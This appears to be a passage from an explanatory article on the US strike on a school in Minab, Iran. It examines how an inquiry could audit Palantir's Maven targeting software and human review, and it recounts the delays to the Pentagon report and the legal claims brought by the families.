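The responsibility gap also poorly describes what the officials reported, because none of the failures depended on a machine learning something unforeseeable. Auditors had criticised the targeting database in 2020, according to The Decoder. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, including a reduction from ten people to one at Central Command, and none of these staff reviewed the site. Blame is hard to assign because many people each contributed a little,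 and perhaps none of them did enough to deserve all of it.

### What an inquiry would need

An inquiry should begin with the history of the school's entry in the targeting database, including who last reviewed it and which images they used. If staff had already listed the site as a first-day target in plans written without Maven, AI probably did not select it. If the site appeared only after Maven had ranked the candidates, investigators would need to find out which part of the platform moved it up. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources and includes ordinary software as well as AI, so a target having "emerged" from it does not prove that a model chose it.

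Investigators would then need the same version records and logs as any auditor of an AI system. With a preserved copy of each model, they could rerun the ranking, first with the original data and then with the analyst's 2019 note added. If the school stayed on the list in the second run, connecting the databases would not have been enough to prevent the recommendation. If a model gives different answers to the same input, they would have to repeat each run many times.

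Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. Running these functions on the old record would show whether the software could have caught the mistake. Even if it could have, that would not prove Palantir was negligent, because the contract may never have required such a check. The inquiry should therefore also read the contract, the training materials and whatever approval Maven had received, to learn why staff thought the software would make this check.

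The hardest question is how much people relied on the recommendation. Access logs could show who opened the satellite images and for how long. If 20 reviewers had 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, they could spend about 14 minutes on each, which might be enough to notice a football pitch but not to research the building's history. Investigators would have to interview the reviewers to learn what they thought they were checking. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. If it skipped that step because of the software, AI would have contributed to the strike even if every model worked as designed.

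### Who has answered so far

Cooper told the House of Representatives in May that the damage was connected to an American attack, according to ABC Color, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, according to Bloomberg's sources.

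The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 27 November, nine months after the strike. By comparison, Central Command took about seven months to publish a redacted report on the American attack that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015.

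The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its inquiry report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would work better, because the Pentagon could delay the report by saying the inquiry is unfinished. The Senate's draft also calls for the report's release.

A published report on the Minab strike might explain it without holding anyone to account. A US Army inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait looked only at the facts and circumstances and recommended no discipline, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. An official said that investigating wrongdoing would have required a different approach. A narrow inquiry can encourage witnesses to speak openly, but somebody would still have to decide whether anyone broke the law in the Minab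 strike.

The families have begun a civil claim in Tehran, where a court held the first hearing on 24 November. An Iranian vice-president says Iran has also started proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Iranian state television. All of these cases will be hard to win. The main American law on compensation claims against the government excludes harm from combat in wartime and claims that arise abroad. European courts will probably have to recognise the United States' immunity, since the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states keep it even when their armed forces are accused of serious violations of the law of war. Iran could enforce a judgment from its own courts only against American property it can reach.
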